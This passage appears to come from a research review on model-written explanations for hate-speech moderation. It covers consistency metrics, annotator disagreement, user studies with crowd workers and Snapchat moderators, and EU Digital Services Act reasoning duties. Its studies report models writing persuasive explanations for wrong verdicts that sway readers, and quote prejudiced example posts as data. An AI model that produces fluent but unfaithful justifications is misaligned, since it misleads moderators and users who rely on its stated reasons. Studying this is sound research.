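Consistent explanations raised scores by 1.5 to 9.7 points over ordinary ones in all six comparisons. The largest gain, which Yi-1.5's student made with only 10 examples, is the least certain. The student scored 68.0 with ordinary explanations and 81.9 with consistent ones, with margins of error of about 12 and 8 points. With 20 examples, the gain was 5.5 points.

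It is less clear whether the gains show that the explanations are more faithful. The first models judged more than 90% of reviews correctly, so a student could match their verdicts more often simply by getting better at spotting fake reviews. An explanation that teaches useful signs of deception would help the student do this, even if the first model had relied on different signs. The mismatch would show up mainly on reviews that the first model got wrong.

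*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* applied the same training method to a different kind of agreement, between the parts of the input that influenced a model's decision and the parts that influenced its explanation. The training improved agreement without reducing accuracy, and the gains carried over to other subject areas. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data achieved much less.

### Consistent and wrong

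A prejudiced model can do well on all these measures. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that the hiring sentence is harmless. Its explanation is that the sentence merely states a fact about women's qualifications, and when this explanation is added to the input, the probability rises to 95%. $C$ is then 2.1, which Zhao and Daumé would call consistent. The explanation supports the verdict and may well be faithful to how the model reached it, but the explanation and the verdict are both wrong.

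In an example from Mothilal and colleagues, a text claims that the idea of science as a "male endeavor" is scientifically sound. Ministral classified the text as harmless, giving as reasons that it attacks nobody, discusses an idea and promotes no harm. When asked whether another reason was required, the model repeated its verdict and added that the text doesn't imply women are incapable of science. The researchers class this reply as nonsensical because it doesn't answer the question. If Ministral had answered "yes" before adding the same sentence, it could have received a high necessity score for an explanation that misses the point of the text.

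Mothilal and colleagues anticipate this objection. They say they judge the form of the reasoning, not the values in it, and do not assume a correct verdict. They note that in informal logic, people can reason well on both sides of a disputed question. They also assume that a model's arguments will be acceptable to some audience.

This limits what the scores are meant to show, but it doesn't answer the objection. One of informal logic's three requirements is that premises be acceptable, and the method assumes this instead of testing it. Almost any prejudice is acceptable to some audience, including the groups whose tweets make up much of *Latent Hatred*. The original paper's ideal reasoner also has the best possible knowledge, so wouldn't claim that women are less qualified.

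Consistency is more useful for rejecting explanations than for approving them. If a model gives the same reason for opposite verdicts, a moderator has grounds to distrust that reason, even without knowing which verdict is right. Someone still has to check whether a consistent explanation is true of the text, and people will sometimes disagree about that.

### Keeping the annotators' reasons apart

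Muscato and colleagues studied what happens when an evaluation keeps disagreements between annotators. They used the words annotators highlighted, which are easier to compare than sentences. One post in HateXplain calls people who favour illegal immigration and "islamic culture refugees" idiots, liberal progressives and globalists. Two annotators labelled it hate speech and one labelled it offensive. All three marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists", but only the third marked "idiot", "culture" and "refugees".

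The usual method of combining annotations keeps the majority label and the words that most annotators marked. For this post, the label becomes "hate speech" and the insult "idiot" is dropped from the reference, although it may be why the third annotator chose "offensive". A model that highlights "idiot" therefore scores lower. Muscato and colleagues instead weight each label and word by how many annotators chose it, so "immigration" gets 1 and "idiot" gets 1/3. On this post, a model trained on the majority answers marked exactly the majority's words and predicted "hate speech". A model trained on the weighted answers marked every word that any annotator had chosen and gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7.

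They trained BERT models with both methods on HateXplain and on a collection of Portuguese Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. The table shows results for one of the methods. The first and third rows compare the models with the merged answers, and the other two use measures designed for graded answers.

| Measure | HateXplain, merged training | HateXplain, weighted training | Portuguese, merged training | Portuguese, weighted training |
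|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on majority label | 0.696 | 0.684 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| Accuracy on spread of labels | 0.644 | 0.694 | 0.877 | 0.876 |
| F1 on majority's words | 0.651 | 0.681 | 0.745 | 0.655 |
| Ranking of words by importance | 0.753 | 0.798 | 0.831 | 0.814 |

On HateXplain, keeping the annotators' disagreement lowers ordinary accuracy by about one point and improves the other three measures. On the Portuguese comments, where two experts agreed much more often, it helps little and makes the highlights worse. Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer representations generally do better, but these results suggest that the benefit depends on how much the annotators disagree. They used one fixed random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

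The choice of reference labels also affects which model scores best. Across about ten versions of the models, the correlation between F1 on the majority labels and F1 on the weighted labels, which reflect the full range of opinion, was -0.58 for HateXplain and 0.31 for the Portuguese comments. With so few versions, neither correlation is reliably different from zero, but these results give no reason to assume that models scoring well on the majority labels will also score well on the weighted ones.

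When five people rated the highlights directly, scoring 40 examples from 1 to 5, their agreement was still low. One post says that girls joining the Boy Scouts had better be there to bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". The model highlighted seven words, including "joining", "bring", "real" and "women". The raters gave two 4s, a 3, a 2 and a 1 when asked whether the highlights made sense. None of those words states the stereotype that women belong in the kitchen, so raters have to infer it before they can judge whether the highlights point to it.

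This approach would be harder to apply to free-text explanations. A program can give "idiot" a weight of 1/3, but it can't average "women belong in the kitchen" with "girls don't belong in the Boy Scouts". It could instead compare a model's explanation with each annotator's statement separately and report all the scores. These would distinguish an explanation that fully matches one reading from a vague one that partly matches several, even if their averages were the same.

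## How explanations affect moderators and other readers

Moderators have to decide whether a post breaks a rule, often within seconds. An explanation can make these decisions more accurate or faster, but readers can also like one that does neither, so ratings of informativeness or preference are not enough to show whether it helps. Four studies collected evidence on these effects, and explanations that did well on one measure often brought no improvement on another.

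### More accurate, but slower

In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested whether people judge subtle posts more accurately when they can read what the posts imply. They had 454 American crowd workers act as moderators for 30 posts from the Social Bias Frames corpus. Ten posts were easy to judge, ten were subtly toxic, such as "You mean your boyfriend coded it up in a week!", and ten were harmless but looked toxic, often because of swearing. A classifier had misjudged all 20 hard posts. Workers could allow a post, let users hide it, put a warning in front of it or block it.

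One group of workers saw only the posts. A second group also saw the name of the target group, supplied by GPT-3.5. A third saw GPT-3.5's full explanation, including the implied stereotype, and a fourth saw explanations that the researchers had written. For a harmless post, the explanation might be "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

The researchers' explanations raised accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by 7.2 percentage points compared with no explanation, and GPT-3.5's raised it by 2.4. With about 110 workers in each group, the margin of error is roughly 4 points, so GPT-3.5's gain may be due to chance. The median worker took 10.6 seconds per post without help and about 15 seconds with any of the three kinds of help. The name of the target group is only a word or two but still added 4 seconds, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to extra thinking rather than reading. The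 name alone didn't make the work easier. Of the workers who saw only the name, 56% found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw a full explanation.

GPT-3.5 helped less on average because it was often wrong, explaining only six of the ten subtly toxic posts correctly. When it was right, its explanations could help as much as the researchers' own. About 40% of unaided workers flagged a post that demeans transgender people, and the share rose by 20.5 points with GPT-3.5's explanation and by 18.4 with the researchers'. GPT-3.5 called another toxic post harmless, and accuracy on that post fell from 55.4% without an explanation to 39.8% with GPT-3.5's. The researchers chose these two posts as examples, and the margins of error are about 13 points, but the results suggest that workers followed GPT-3.5's explanations whether they were right or wrong.

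The workers hardly noticed the difference in quality. After the task, 77.1% of those with GPT-3.5's explanations agreed that the explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78.1% for the researchers' explanations. A company choosing between the two based on this survey would have had no reason to prefer the more accurate one.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the researchers, who also wrote the expert explanations. Each of these explanations pointed to the expected answer, so a worker who believed them all would have scored 100%. But when the researchers merged the four options into "toxic" and "not toxic", workers with expert explanations were right about only 64.1% of the subtly toxic posts. Many evidently read the implied stereotype and still didn't consider the post toxic. Liberal participants agreed with the researchers more often than conservative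 ones, and some of the expected answers are debatable. For example, the researchers labelled a joke about incest in Alabama as toxic and a joke that Jesus's favourite gun is a nail gun as harmless.

### Faster, but no more accurate

Crowd workers are new to the job, so they may have more to gain from explanations than people who know the rules by heart. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, worked with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three settings:

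- the post alone;
- the post with a *generic* explanation, the general rule that it supposedly broke;
- the post with a *structured* explanation, which tagged the relevant words. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

The moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post. Structured explanations reduced this by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, while generic ones made no difference. Over eight hours of continuous reviewing, the saving would add up to about 35 minutes. The order of the settings also mattered. Three moderators became slower with the tags, and all three had seen the tagged posts first, when they were still getting used to the kind of post.

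In a survey afterwards, 21 of the 25 moderators preferred the structured explanations, but only nine had become significantly faster with them. At least 12 therefore preferred them without becoming significantly faster. Most moderators looked at the generic explanations only when in doubt, and three ignored them completely.

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even when the explanation was wrong. These results look more reassuring than those of *BiasX*, but they come from a milder test. The researchers used human annotations as explanations because the best available model had an F1 of only 53. To make some explanations wrong, they moved a tag in 10% of the posts but correctly presented those posts as violations, so a moderator who trusted the faulty tags would still have reached the right verdict.

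Another 10% of the posts broke no rule, and only these could show whether moderators believed a false accusation. One such post read "Women like me are scum? Shut up". Its faulty explanation tagged the insult but not the reply that rejects it. Accuracy on these posts didn't change significantly either, which suggests that experienced moderators still read the whole post. But the study never presented a hateful post as harmless, the kind of error that misled the workers in *BiasX*.

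Tags have the same limit as highlights when the meaning is implicit, because no words in a post like the hiring sentence state the stereotype. The Snapchat moderators said that in their regular work they are most often unsure because of slang, unknown words or symbols, and missing cultural context, none of which a tag explains. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding free-text explanations for complex posts, and expect these to improve accuracy but not speed. That fits the *BiasX* results, but the two studies differ in their participants, posts and explanations, so the contrast between their results may not come only from using sentences instead of tags.

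*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes a similar system, in which models handle easy cases automatically and write out reasons for hard ones. Only a small share of posts would then take an extra 4 seconds. But it is difficult to know which posts are hard. *BiasX* used posts that a classifier had got wrong. If a classifier misclassified the hiring sentence with high confidence, the sentence would be treated as an easy case and no moderator would see it.

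### Arguing for either verdict

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested how much an explanation can influence a reader. They took 100 tweets from *HateXplain*, 50 that most of its annotators had labelled hateful and 50 that most had labelled normal. For each tweet, they asked GPT-3 to explain why it was hateful and, separately, why it was not, so at least one of the two explanations defended the wrong label.

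The 2,400 American participants rated how hateful a tweet was on a scale of 1 to 5. Some saw no explanation, some saw one and some saw both. Those who saw explanations also rated them for fluency, informativeness, soundness and persuasiveness. The table shows averages for GPT-3's short explanations.

| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Normal tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness, no explanation | 3.16 | 3.96 |
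| Hatefulness, after "why it is hateful" | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Hatefulness, after "why it is not hateful" | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Hatefulness, after both | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Persuasiveness of "why it is hateful" | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| Persuasiveness of "why it is not hateful" | 3.03 | 2.33 |

An explanation for the wrong label moved the average rating towards that label, by 0.48 points for normal tweets and 0.39 for hateful ones. For normal tweets, readers found the wrong explanation more persuasive than the right one (3.37 against 3.03) and rated it as more fluent, informative and sound. A platform that chose explanations by such ratings would have picked those that wrongly called a normal tweet hateful more often than those that correctly called it normal.

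Many of the normal tweets contained slurs or other offensive words, which may have made it easier for GPT-3 to argue that they were hateful. One of *HateXplain*'s three annotators had also labeled half of the normal tweets "hateful", so some "wrong" explanations merely agreed with the minority vote. When the researchers asked GPT-3 to reason step by step, the gap in persuasiveness for normal tweets almost disappeared (3.27 against 3.21).

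One Twitter user told readers to ban Nazis before worrying about the user's own tweets. Three people who read this tweet without an explanation rated its hatefulness 2, 2 and 4. Three others read GPT-3's explanation that the tweet "downplays the severity of Nazi ideology", which is close to the opposite of what it does. They rated it 4, 1 and 4, which changed the majority judgment to hateful. Three people who read the opposite explanation rated it 2, 1 and 1.

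Wang and colleagues report that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority verdict of three people who saw an explanation differed from that of three people who didn't. But people disagree about such tweets anyway, as the ratings of 2, 2 and 4 show, so two groups without explanations would also have reached different verdicts on some of them. When people read both short explanations, many tweets still got a different label, although the average ratings hardly moved. The shifts in the average ratings are therefore better evidence of persuasion than the 20% figure.

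The researchers recommend showing both explanations side by side. With the step-by-step versions, this produced fewer changed verdicts, but the pairs averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received one didn't scroll to the end. At a typical speed of about 240 words a minute, reading a pair takes over 40 seconds, more than twice as long as the Snapchat moderators spent on an entire post. GPT-3 is a very old model, and current models could probably argue more convincingly for a wrong verdict.

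### Fluent explanations of mistakes

*Explain the Flag*, by Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, describes a system that checks a tweet in two ways. It looks up the tweet's words in a vocabulary of derogatory terms drawn from Wiktionary, then asks a language model whether any match is offensive in context. Separately, the model judges whether the tweet attacks people for who they are. If both checks flag the tweet, the model merges the two explanations into one.

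The 18 volunteers who evaluated the system belonged to or collaborated with organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights and online safety. They labelled 1,600 tweets in English, French and Greek. For the tweets that the system had flagged, they rated the explanations on content (relevance, completeness and correctness) and fluency (grammar and readability). The researchers ran the system with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and with small Llama-based models. The table also shows precision, the share of flagged tweets that most annotators also considered hateful.

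| Language and model | Precision | Content, 1 to 5 | Fluency, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude | 92% | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| English, Llama-based | 82% | 3.92 | 4.59 |
| French, Claude | 96% | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| French, Llama-based | 92% | 4.40 | 4.66 |
| Greek, Claude | 75% | 3.35 | 4.12 |
| Greek, Llama-based | 82% | 3.19 | 4.04 |

Explanations of wrong verdicts got lower marks for content even when they were fluent, but the researchers don't give separate averages for them, so the size of the drop is unknown. Wrong verdicts can't fully explain the low content scores in Greek, though the researchers suggest they are a main reason. The Llama-based models had the same precision in English and Greek, yet their content scores differ by 0.73. Claude's Greek output contained 17 more wrong flags per 100 than its English output. Even if each had lost the maximum of 4 points, the average would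 have fallen by only 0.68, but it fell by 0.89. The Greek explanations of correct verdicts were probably worse too, or the Greek raters were stricter.

When raters gave a Greek explanation a low score and named a problem, they chose "irrelevant information" more than half the time and "incorrect details" less than 2% of the time. An explanation can be accurate about a word and still support a wrong verdict. The Greek word for "sister" is also a slur for gay men. If the system mistook a remark about someone's sister for the slur, it could accurately explain the slur's meaning and history, but the explanation would be irrelevant to the tweet. Raters also said that some explanations exaggerated how toxic a tweet was.

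These volunteers were well placed to catch such errors because they knew the subject and had already labelled the tweets themselves, so they could compare the system's judgement with their own. A moderator who reads the explanation first has no earlier judgement to compare it with. The high scores for English and French show that experts approved of the explanations, but the study couldn't show whether they help moderators, because it had no group without explanations and didn't time anyone.

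### What the Digital Services Act requires

People whose posts a platform has removed are another audience, and in the European Union the law entitles them to reasons. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to hosting services, which store content for their users and include social networks. They must send a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they remove or demote a user's content, stop payments for it, or suspend the user's service or account because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. The legal text from the Council of the EU sets out the minimum contents:

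- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long;
- the facts and circumstances that the provider relied on, including, where relevant, whether it acted on a report;
- any use of automated means to find the content or make the decision;
- the law or contract term that the provider relied on, and "explanations as to why" the content is illegal or incompatible with that term;
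- how the user can challenge the decision.

The statement must also be easy to understand and "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", so that the user can appeal effectively. The duty doesn't apply if the provider has no electronic contact details for the user, if the content is deceptive high-volume commercial material such as spam, or if the provider is carrying out certain official orders. Husovec (2024) adds in *Fair Moderation Process* that Article 17 arguably doesn't cover a warning label on its own if the post stays fully visible.

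Article 17 doesn't mention stereotypes, target groups or implied meaning, and it doesn't prescribe a format, so a platform doesn't need a free-text account of implied harm for every hateful post. For a post with a slur, it could probably cite the rule, quote the slur and say that it attacks a protected group. But quoting the hiring sentence beside a rule against demeaning women would not explain why it breaks the rule, because the sentence doesn't say anything demeaning outright. The most natural way to give the required explanation is to state the implication that women are less qualified. A moderator could write this, or the platform could use a template for common stereotypes. A language model could also write it, since Husovec notes that nothing in the provision prohibits an automated system from issuing the statement.

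But a convincing explanation isn't enough, because the Act requires providers to give the facts and grounds they relied on, which is close to requiring faithfulness. An explanation citing what the hiring sentence implies would be accurate if a moderator had removed the sentence for that implication, but it would misstate the basis for the decision if a classifier had removed it merely because "women" appears near "hire". The Act also requires online platforms above a certain size to have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, which can't be fully automated. A fluent explanation for a mistaken removal could still mislead those staff if they read it before the post.

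Platforms must also notify people whose reports they reject. The Act doesn't explicitly require them to give the same explanation, but Husovec argues that it should be read that way, since people can't appeal effectively without knowing the grounds. Under that reading, a platform would need to explain why it considers a remark acceptable, which most systems built to explain hate have rarely done.

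Platforms' statements often give much less detail. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that platforms tend to cite a violation of their terms without saying which term the user violated or why. Such statements resemble the generic explanations that most Snapchat moderators consulted only when in doubt, but those moderators could see the specific rule. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found that vague classifications persisted and that platforms had not substantially improved their reporting. It also cites research in which users accepted moderation decisions more readily when platforms explained them clearly. That is a reason to explain decisions, but acceptance doesn't show that a decision was right, and a persuasive explanation could discourage a user from appealing a mistaken removal.

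Outsiders can't easily check for such mistakes. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, online platforms must include the type of restriction, the grounds and the facts in the statements they submit to a public database. But the database leaves out the posts themselves, as *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out, so a researcher can't see whether the stated reason fits the post.
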